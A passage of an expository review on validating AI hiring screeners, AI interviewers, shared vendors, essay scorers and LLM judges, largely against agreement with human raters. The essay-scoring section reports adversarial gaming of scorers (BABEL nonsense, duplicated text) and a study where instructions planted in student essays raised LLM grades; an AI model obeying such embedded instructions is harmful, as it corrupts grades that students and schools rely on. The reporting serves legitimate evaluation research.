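| Who selects | Yield, 2020 draft | Yield, 2025 version | Black or Hispanic, 2020 draft | Black or Hispanic, 2025 version |
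|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Fixed system | 15% | not included | under 3% | not included |
| Updating system | 30% | 32% | under 5% | 4.2% |
| Exploring system | 25% | 27% | about 24% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants. The updating system selected them far less often than the recruiters did, and the exploring system far more often. Neither system was given diversity as a goal. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them. Work history accounted for more of the variation in bonuses than race or sex did.

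The exploring system had access to each applicant's race, which raises legal questions about treating people differently by race. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24 to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' share, and yield dropped slightly. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent. Asian applicants often had unusual education and work histories, and the system no longer had data showing that they belonged to the largest group.

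There is less evidence that exploration helped the company learn. The exploring system's estimated yield was slightly lower than the updating system's, as expected if it used some interviews to gather information. The two yields were about equal by the end of the 16 months, but the estimates were too noisy to show a difference at any point. The researchers also ran simulations in which the quality of one group rose steadily through 2018. When that group was Black applicants, the exploring system detected the change much sooner, because the updating system selected so few of them. In the simulations, unlike the real records, every applicant had a known result.

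### Estimating results for people without interviews

The yields in the table depend on how the researchers filled in the missing results. They tried three approaches. The first used only the 2,275 people whom the company had interviewed, so no results were missing. The researchers built a model to rank these people by how strongly recruiters would have favoured them, then compared that ranking with the systems' rankings.

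The model of the recruiters copied their decisions reasonably well. Given one interviewee and one rejected applicant at random, it ranked the interviewee higher 77 percent of the time. But interviewees with higher scores from this model were slightly less likely to be hired. The company had hired 7.5 percent of those who were in the top half of only the recruiters' model's ranking, and 16.7 percent of those who were in the top half of only the updating system's ranking. In the bail study, by contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of the judges did much better than the judges.

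This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, whose main contribution could be rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview. So the researchers also estimated yields for the whole pool, by letting interviewees stand in for similar people without interviews. If recruiters interview one in 50 applicants of a certain kind, each of those interviewees counts as 50 people. If they interview one in ten of another kind, each counts as ten. Averaging the results of the interviewees whom a system would also have selected, with these weights, gives the 32 and 27 percent in the table. (The 2020 draft used a cruder method, which matched people only on race, sex and level of education.)

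The method works only if recruiters sometimes interview every kind of applicant that the system selects. Li and colleagues checked this and found no applicants whose estimated chance of an interview was close to zero. Where experts always reject a certain kind of case, there are no observed outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. That helps if the experts are right, but if they share a mistake, it adds the mistake to the data.

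Reweighting also assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded details, those interviewed are no better than those rejected. The insurance company's records violate this assumption, because its recruiters chose people by their cover letters. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers have information that the data omit, researchers can in general establish only a range for a system's performance. The assumption is more plausible at the other company than in most places, because its recruiters never met the applicants and generally saw no cover letters. But they did see some details that the systems lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university, where the data gave only its region and whether it ranked highly.

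### Lenient and strict screeners

The researchers could test that assumption because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th.

Suppose a strict and a lenient recruiter each read 1,000 applications, and the strict one interviews 40 people while the lenient one interviews 60. The two piles are alike on average, so the extra 20 interviews are due to leniency. If the company hires eight of the 40 and nine of the 60, the extra 20 interviews led to one hire. That is a hiring rate of 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the strict recruiter's interviews, so the recruiters are evidently picking the best people first. If this pattern remains after controlling for everything in the data, they are using information that the data omit.

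Li and colleagues found that the company was no more likely to hire a strict recruiter's interviewees than a lenient one's, and if anything slightly less likely. This held with or without adjusting for applicants' recorded details. So the recruiters do not seem to have had useful hidden information, which makes the reweighted estimates more believable.

This test has two limits. First, a strict recruiter with poor judgment and a lenient one with good judgment could choose equally good interviewees, which would hide that both were using extra information. Second, the test covers only applicants whom some recruiters would interview and others would not. It leaves out the large majority whom even lenient recruiters reject, and most of the systems' new choices could come from that group.

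The researchers used the same differences to estimate the results of these borderline applicants directly. This method doesn't assume that recruiters lack hidden information, but it does assume that applicants are assigned to recruiters at random and that a recruiter affects an applicant's chance of a job only by granting or refusing the interview. It also assumes that a lenient recruiter would interview everyone whom a strict one would. If the two preferred different people, the difference between their results would not describe any borderline group. The data fit these assumptions fairly well. Leniency was unrelated to applicants' characteristics, and models of strict and lenient recruiters gave similar scores to the same people, with a correlation of 0.69.

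Among borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5 percent of those the updating system scored above the median and 5.6 percent of those it scored below. For the exploring system, the figures were 8.5 and 6.3 percent. These gaps are much smaller than the tripling in the table, partly because they compare halves of a borderline group rather than a system's top choices. Judging by the reported standard errors, chance could explain either gap. The evidence that the systems would have nearly tripled the yield therefore comes mostly from reweighting.

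### Being hired and doing the job well

Every yield in the study measures how well a system predicts the company's hiring decisions. Interviewers graded candidates on communication and "cultural fit" as well as technical skill, and their opinions could be biased. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they test whether the systems improve the company's decisions by its own standards.

Exploration does not remove this problem, just as noise did not remove it in Cowgill's model. If interviewers wrongly reject capable applicants from small colleges, more interviews will help the exploring system estimate more precisely how interviewers treat these applicants, but not how well the applicants would do the job.

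The label also depends on applicants' own decisions, since about half of those who received offers turned them down. A system trained on hires will give a low score to a strong candidate if similar people usually go elsewhere. The researchers therefore trained other versions to predict offers. These again beat the recruiters, and the difference in diversity remained. Under 2 percent of the applicants the updating system chose were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 15 percent of those the exploring system chose.

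Recruiters might have had a good reason to choose people who were less likely to be hired if those people did better work once they joined. To check this, the researchers compared scores with mid-year performance ratings for 180 employees and promotion records for 233. Employees who scored highly on the model of the recruiters were less likely to get the top rating. They were also promoted less often, but that could be chance. Employees who scored highly on the exploring system were more likely to be promoted, but not clearly more likely to get the top rating. The updating system's scores had no clear relation to either outcome, although the version trained on offers did predict top ratings.

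There is no sign in these records that the recruiters were giving up hires to get better employees, but they aren't enough to establish that the systems would have found better ones. Everyone with a rating had already satisfied a recruiter and the interviewers and accepted an offer, so the selective labels problem returns at a later stage. Selection may also have distorted the results, as at Oregon, because employees with résumés that recruiters usually reject may have needed some exceptional strength to be hired. The sample is also small, with only 13 percent of the 180 rated employees, or about 23, receiving the top rating.

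More ratings of the same kind would reduce the role of chance, but they would still be managers' opinions and cover only people the company had hired. To learn whether its interviewers were rejecting good workers, the company would have to hire some applicants who had failed the interview and measure their work the same way as everyone else's.

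## AI interviewers and shared screening software

The screeners in the last two sections chose among applicants using information that recruiters mostly already had. Newer systems can interview applicants, which gives employers information that résumés don't contain. Researchers have tested AI interviews in several recent field experiments with real applicants, but they measured success in different ways.

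Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, gave recruiters a report on each applicant's interview with an AI system, then counted how many shortlisted applicants passed an interview with a hiring manager. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, had an AI voice system interview applicants in place of a recruiter, then followed the hires through their first month at work. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had an AI system and professional recruiters score the same recorded interviews, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later.

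| What the AI did | Measure of success | Result with AI | Result without AI | Who determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave recruiters an interview report | Passing the final interview | 46% of those shortlisted | 29% | A hiring manager |
| Interviewed applicants in a live hiring process | Passing the final interview | 54% of those shortlisted | 34% | A hiring manager |
| Interviewed applicants by voice | Getting a job offer | 9.7% of applicants | 8.7% | Recruiters |
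| Interviewed applicants by voice | Starting the job | 18% more often | – | The applicant and the client company's checks |
| Interviewed applicants by voice | Still employed after a month | 17% more often | – | The worker and the employer |
| Scored recorded interviews | New job or role within a year | 7.2 points likelier for each standard deviation of AI score | 3.9 points for each standard deviation of recruiters' score | The applicant and other employers |

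### A hiring manager's verdict

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four authors work. In the first, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. The AI asked about the skills each job required and rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The researchers randomly assigned these 1,108 people to two groups of recruiters. One group saw each applicant's résumé and a score based on its keywords, and the other also saw the AI's report. The hiring managers didn't see the report or know which recruiters had shortlisted each applicant.

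The difference in pass rates was 17.5 points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. The report seems to have helped by exposing false claims. In the second experiment, about 21 percent of the people who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". A software developer who had not seen the AI's ratings checked 60 transcripts for three skills each and agreed with the AI 96 percent of the time. The developer's agreement is better evidence than a match with recruiters' votes, because whether someone can answer questions about JavaScript is much closer to a factual question than whether to hire them.

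The second experiment produced the widely quoted 20-point rise. It began with 34,493 applicants for one junior engineering job, but recruiters shortlisted only 35 people from each group. Of these, 19 passed in the AI group and 12 in the other. If the AI interview had made no difference, a gap this large would still have appeared about 15 percent of the time. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points and made chance a less likely explanation. Recruiters also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from in the AI group, which the researchers calculate could alone have added up to 4.5 points.

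Both experiments show that one interview can predict the result of another, perhaps partly because the AI and the hiring managers both favour confident talkers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that a fluent AI interview may reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. Aka and colleagues have no data on performance at work, but they checked LinkedIn after five months. Of those who had passed the AI interview, 23 percent reported a new job, compared with 21 percent of those who had failed it and 16 percent of those who had not completed it. Finishing the interview may therefore be a better sign of how hard someone is looking for work than the result is of their prospects.

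### Starting a job and staying in it

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let another 13,396 applicants choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide. Recruiters made every offer decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test, so the AI collected information but did not evaluate applicants.

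Recruiters decide who gets an offer, so the 12 percent rise in offers could mean only that the AI made applicants look better to them. Recruiters also gave higher marks to interviews the AI had conducted. But people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6 percent more likely to start the job and 6 percent more likely to be employed a month later. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards, more of the people they hired should have dropped out.

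Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, applies the second figure to people who had started work, but in the paper it covers everyone who accepted an offer. Job starts and one-month retention rose by about the same proportion, so people who started must have stayed at roughly the same rate in both groups. The gain came from more people turning up and passing the client's checks.

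These outcomes matter to an employer in an industry where up to 60 percent of workers may leave each year, and they don't depend on an interviewer's opinion the way an offer does. But they are a narrow measure of success, because someone can last a month in a call centre while handling calls badly, or leave because a better employer wants them. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the productivity of hired workers did not decline. So the company made more hires with no apparent loss of quality, but there is no evidence that the new hires were better at the work.

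It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI's questions. In the human group, the recruiter who conducted an interview judged it, while recruiters in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test and less to their own interview scores. Separating these effects would have required a group in which one recruiter conducted the interview and another judged it.

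The recruiters had not expected these results. Nearly half (48 percent) predicted that retention would be worse after AI interviews, and only 13 percent predicted that it would be better. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

### A scorer trained on experts' ratings

Avery and colleagues tested an AI scorer that a commercial interview platform had trained to model human judges, using more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. The researchers used it to score 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. Four professional recruiters scored the same interviews without knowing about the AI. They watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI used only transcripts.

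The AI's scores correlated with the recruiters' scores at 0.43, well below the 0.66 correlation between recruiters. An employer that judged the AI by its agreement with these recruiters would probably have thought it mediocre, but its scores predicted what happened to the applicants better than the recruiters' scores did. Among applicants who had been unemployed, an AI score one standard deviation higher went with a 7.9-point higher chance of having found work, compared with 1.2 points for the recruiters' scores. Only the AI's scores predicted who held a senior position.

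Neither the AI's scores nor the recruiters' strongly predicted who got a new job or role. The AI's scores accounted for about 2 percent of the variation (a correlation of about 0.14), and the recruiters' for 0.6 percent (about 0.08).

Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' weaker results partly to inconsistency. The recruiters' scores drifted during the day, and they tended to give later answers much the same score as the first. However, noise explains only part of the gap. The recruiters' reliability was 0.66, and dividing 0.08 by its square root gives about 0.10, which is roughly how well their scores would have predicted new jobs if random disagreements had been averaged out. The rest of the gap may be because the experts behind the AI had a better policy than these four recruiters. It could also be chance, because the difference in how well the two scores predicted a new job was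 only weakly significant.

Getting a new job is a more independent test than another interview at the same company, but it still depends on what other employers think of the applicant. Some of those employers may have used the same scorer, since more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the platform at the time. If so, the AI's scores partly predicted the effect of its own later recommendations.

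The scorer also could not assess people who declined a recorded interview. Of those invited to one, 40 percent completed it, compared with 68 percent of those invited to a live online interview. In a third group, which had no interview, 85 percent confirmed that they were still interested. Recorded interviews put off many well-qualified people, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Among the people who completed one, the AI favoured women more than the recruiters did. Men made up 42 percent of the AI's top tenth of candidates and 63 percent of the recruiters'.

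### One vendor and 156 employers

When many employers buy from the same vendor, an error in its systems can affect the same applicant at several companies. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), using records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover almost 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

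The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play the games similarly to those employees. On average, it recommends 58 percent of applicants for a position, and employers usually reject the rest without further review.

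The label here is whether someone already has the job, which may also have been the label for Amazon's tool. This label is closer to the criterion if the employer picks its best workers as examples, but with typical workers the model mostly learns whom the company used to hire. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not check whether the recommendations were valid.

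They could check for *adverse impact*. In US practice, a selection method has adverse impact if it passes one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, so no group falls below the four-fifths threshold.

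But combining positions can hide large differences. If one job recommends 60 percent of White applicants and 40 percent of Black applicants, and another does the reverse, the totals can be equal even though each job has adverse impact against one group. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6 percent had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 percent against Asian applicants. These positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people and 15 percent of those from Asian people. This happened even though the games do not ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Only about 40 percent of applicants had reported their race, so the analysis probably missed some affected positions.

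### Losing second chances

Bommasani and colleagues also counted people whom the systems rejected everywhere they applied. They made up 10 percent of applicants to four positions and 4 percent of applicants to ten. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the shares would have been about 3 percent and one in 6,000. This comparison is rough, but the researchers also found significantly more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used the actual rejection rate for each position.

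Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other employers. One bad morning can therefore count against an applicant at several companies, whereas with separate human interviewers it would affect only one application. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 40 percent of capable applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject about 1 percent of capable applicants (0.4 to the fifth power). If they all use the same model and the same data, they all reject the same 40 percent. A capable applicant passes screening at three employers on average in both cases, but with the shared model, each applicant passes at either all five or none.

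Employers also lose a chance to learn if they all apply the same mistaken criterion, because none of them will have records that could reveal the mistake. When companies judge applicants differently, a person whom one company underrates may do well at another, and the second company's records will show it. Cowgill found this benefit in inconsistent recruiters, and differences between companies extend it across the labour market.

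Repeated rejection isn't always an error, since some people may be unsuited to every job they apply for. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the rejected applicants would have done well. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance. But those researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent human judges would often reject the same people. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the repetition comes from sharing a vendor.

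Applying more widely would help people avoid being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. In a simulation where people applied to jobs related to their own choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

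### When recruiters follow the system

Employers often have a person make the final decision to catch the system's errors. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each task, each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The researchers signaled race through names and memberships in student and cultural groups, and chose work histories that other people had rated as similar in quality.

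Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice was balanced. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. They followed the advice whether it matched or contradicted common racial stereotypes. The advice influenced even some participants who thought it was poor or unimportant.

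The experiment may overstate how often recruiters would follow bad advice about applicants who clearly differ. Its candidates were of similar quality, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI and could treat its recommendation as a tie-breaker. But many real hiring decisions are also close, and a small preference repeated across thousands of them can exclude many people.

Once recruiters follow a system, their decisions are no longer an independent test of it. Suppose the insurance company's system and its recruiters would disagree about 300 of 1,000 applications if the recruiters worked alone. After the company introduces the system, the recruiters accept its recommendation in half of those cases. Agreement rises from 70 to 85 percent, although neither the system nor the recruiters' own judgment has improved. In Cowgill's study, recruiters agreed with the screener much more often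 when they knew its decision.

If the company retrains the system on the new decisions, the 150 cases in which recruiters deferred to it become training labels that look like human agreement with the system but are copies of its output. If the system had been wrongly marking down people without insurance experience, the new data would contain fewer corrections of that error than the old data did. A test on held-out decisions from the same period would have the same fault.

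The company can avoid this by having recruiters judge a random sample of applications before seeing any recommendation, and by storing those first judgments separately. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues and Avery and colleagues, the people whose judgments served as a comparison never saw the AI's assessments, so agreement could be measured independently.

### What employers have to prove

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer whose selection method has adverse impact by race or sex may have to show that the method is *job-related*. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) set out how. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) describes the two usual kinds of evidence. *Criterion-related validity* is a statistical relation between scores and a measure of job performance,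 such as productivity, turnover or supervisor ratings. *Content validity* is a demonstrated link between what the method scores and what the job requires, as when applicants for a programming job write code.

Agreement with past decisions provides neither kind of evidence. Campion treats a match between software and human raters as evidence of reliability, and reports that the software can match the raters about as well as they match one another, with a correlation of about 0.60. Such a match is only weak evidence of validity. If recruiters' ratings correlate with job performance at 0.30 and the software's scores correlate with those ratings at 0.60, then by the formula in the first section, the software's own validity could be anywhere from −0.58 to 0.94.

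There is direct evidence that some systems predict job outcomes. In the studies Campion reviews, software scores correlated with job performance or turnover at about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections, similar to the correlations for tests of mental ability. Campion concludes that machine learning can meet the legal and professional requirements, but also writes that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". Amazon's tool is a counterexample to that claim.

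By these standards, Jabarian and Henkel's retention data are closer to what an employer would need than Aka and colleagues' pass rates, because turnover is an accepted measure and a hiring manager's verdict doesn't measure job performance. The AI's questions about required programming skills might instead support a claim of content validity.

Federal enforcement has become less certain. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, told agencies to give low priority to cases based on adverse impact without proof of intent. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment law was still unclear. The order did not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

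In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday instead of the employers that used its screening tools. He alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability, and says that more than 100 employers using them rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate or what evidence would justify them. In age cases, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than job-relatedness. Showing that a tool reproduces earlier human decisions would not identify such a factor, because age might have influenced those decisions too.

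New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires audits of automated hiring tools for differences in selection rates, but the audits do not test validity, so a tool that chose applicants at random would normally pass. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers, which would hide the differences they found between positions.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk, even if nobody has shown that they discriminate. Providers must examine training data for bias, state the system's accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

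The Act does not specify what a hiring system's accuracy should be measured against. A provider that described its product as reproducing recruiters' decisions might be able to report agreement with recruiters as accuracy, but it would still have to check those decisions for bias. The Act also requires providers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that awareness may not be enough, since people sometimes followed the AI's advice even when they doubted it.

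## Essay scorers and language models used as judges

Essay scores can't be checked against a later outcome, the way a hiring decision can be checked by seeing whether the employee is still there after a month. Developers of essay-scoring software have therefore relied since the 1960s on agreement with human graders as their main proof that the software works. Developers of language models also rely on this agreement when they use one model to grade the output of another.

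### Counting commas to predict teachers' grades

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, coined the terms *trin* and *prox*. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as apt choice of words. A prox is something a computer can count that approximates a trin, such as the share of the essay's words that are not on a list of common words.

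At least four teachers graded each of 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Page's program counted 30 proxes in every essay, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' grades. This model of the judges, like Goldberg's models of clinicians, was built from their own decisions, and it correlated with the teachers' grades at 0.71. The most useful proxes were average word length, which correlated with the grades at 0.51 on its own, and variation in word length, at 0.53. The number of commas correlated at 0.34, and the number of spelling errors at −0.21.

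Page then used weights fitted to half of the essays to grade the other 138. He printed the correlations among the program and four teachers without labelling which of the five was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page called the five judges "indistinguishable from one another". But the program largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence of a good essay would have left most of the 30 counts, and most of the grade, unchanged.

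Page knew that simulating a teacher's judgment differed from analysing an essay, and he started with simulation because it was easier. But he also treated the teachers' overall grades as the study's "trins", his term for the intrinsic qualities of real interest. Under that definition, a program that matches the teachers' grades has measured the right thing.

His next study shows why the definition is risky. Groups of eight teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, including creativity and mechanics. They agreed less about creativity than about mechanics: the reliability of their average rating was 0.72 for creativity and 0.85 for mechanics. After an adjustment for overfitting, the program's correlation with the ratings was 0.66 for creativity and 0.64 for mechanics. Page divided each correlation by the square root of the reliability, to allow for noise in the ratings, and got 0.78 and 0.69.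 He concluded that the apparent difficulty with creativity came from the teachers' limitations, not the program's.

The correction estimates how well the program would predict the average score from a very large number of similar teachers. This shows how well the program detects creativity only if that average measures creativity. Counts of commas and long words can hardly identify an original idea, so the teachers may have been partly rewarding a large vocabulary.

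### Weighted kappa

Researchers now usually report agreement on essays as *quadratic weighted kappa*. It penalises each essay by the square of the difference between the two grades, so a gap of two grades costs four times as much as a gap of one. It then compares the total with the penalty that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a teacher and a program each grade 100 essays from 1 to 3:

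| | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Teacher gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The program and the teacher agree exactly on 60 essays and differ by one grade on 40, so the observed penalty is 40. If the program had assigned the same number of each grade at random, about 48 essays would have differed by one grade and 18 by two, for a penalty of 48 + (18 × 4) = 120. Kappa is therefore 1 − 40/120, or 0.67. If all 40 disagreements had been two grades apart, the penalty would have been 160 and kappa −0.33, even though the program still matched the teacher on 60 essays.

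Unlike a correlation, kappa falls when a program is consistently too harsh. Suppose a teacher gives half the essays a 2 and the other half a 3, and the program always marks one grade lower. The correlation is perfect, but kappa is 0.33. Kappa alone doesn't show whether a program grades too harshly or ranks essays poorly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. The studies reported kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, mostly above 0.30. The review uses a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is good, and above 0.80 is very good. Half of the studies used GPT-4 and a third used GPT-3.5, so the review describes models that are now old. Still, the kappas vary too widely for one study's result to be quoted as the accuracy of language models in general.

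### Nonsense that earned top marks

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates set out to write essays that had the right proxies for quality but no meaning. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes the program they built in four weeks, which turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking gibberish. One essay contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

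Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination. The site used e-rater, a scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) that adds up weighted features much as Page's program did. Every essay scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Length helped, since 14 of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words.

ETS fitted e-rater's weights to essays by people who were trying to write well. Such writers tend to argue better if they also use rare words and write at length, so vocabulary and length predict human grades. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which works until somebody buys books for show. Testing e-rater's agreement with human graders on ordinary essays cannot reveal this weakness, because hardly any of those essays combine an impressive vocabulary with no meaning.

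Researchers at ETS confirmed the result on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still much too high.

Cahill and colleagues made two replies. First, in high-stakes exams ETS sends an essay to further human graders when e-rater's score is far from a human's, and typically discards the machine's score. Perelman's practice site had no such check. Second, they trained a detector to separate BABEL essays from genuine ones, and it made no errors in 41,260 test cases. When they ran it on 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given all but one of these a 1 or declared them unscorable.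 They obtained a patent on the detector in December 2023.

Perelman answered that the detector is unnecessary because students can't run the generator in an exam hall. They can still memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. As evidence against this worry, Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with rarer synonyms left e-rater's score unchanged 80 to 90 percent of the time. But 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and the experiment didn't test padding.

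Perelman also cites ETS research on real exams in which, as at St George's, a good overall match with human decisions concealed differences between groups. E-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did, and it scored African American test takers lower. The ETS researchers suggested that test takers from mainland China might have memorised long passages, which a human would recognise as off topic.

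### Essay scorers in 2025 and 2026

Scorers that use neural networks instead of hand-picked features still have the problem. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two neural scorers gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30. Ravindran and Choi (2025) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* that pasting in the same text twice raised a more recent model's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

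A system built on GPT-5 models did better. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested it on 545 short answers about how to handle situations at work or in class. The system scored each answer from 1 to 5. Doubling an answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, and restating the question made no difference. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average slightly, to 3.28. Answers to the wrong question averaged 2.38 if that question concerned the same skill and 1.69 if it didn't.

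The design resembles Page's, but with better proxies. A language model checks whether an answer has features such as a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings weights those features. Unlike long words and commas, such features can appear only in an answer that means something. However, Walsh and Ivan work for the company that sells the test, and they did not try the system on fluent nonsense like Perelman's.

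Language models, unlike older scorers, may also follow instructions that a student puts in the essay. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), such instructions added an average of 6.4 points out of 27 when the grading setup had no protection against them.

In the largest recent audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen grade 977 ordinary practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages differed. Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

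A difference of 219 points doesn't matter if a teacher only wants to rank a class, but it matters a lot if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed under the human scores but failed under those of Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli estimated the average gap from 100 essays with human scores and adjusted the model's scores by that amount. The model then wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. The adjustment removed most of the harshness but could not correct the model's ranking of the essays.

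The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nobody knows how reliable those scores are. So Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays, in four sets, that two trained graders had each marked, which allows the same comparison that Page made. The best models' scores correlated with one grader's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the set, while the two graders' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. A model beat the second grader on only one set by correlation and only one by size of error.

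### One judge and two panels

Developers test language models on tasks that have many possible good outputs, such as summarising a news article. Paying people to grade every output is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called an *LLM judge*, to do the grading. To show that the judge is sound, they typically report how well its scores correlate with people's.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much that figure can depend on the human raters. The data were 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate them too.

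| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

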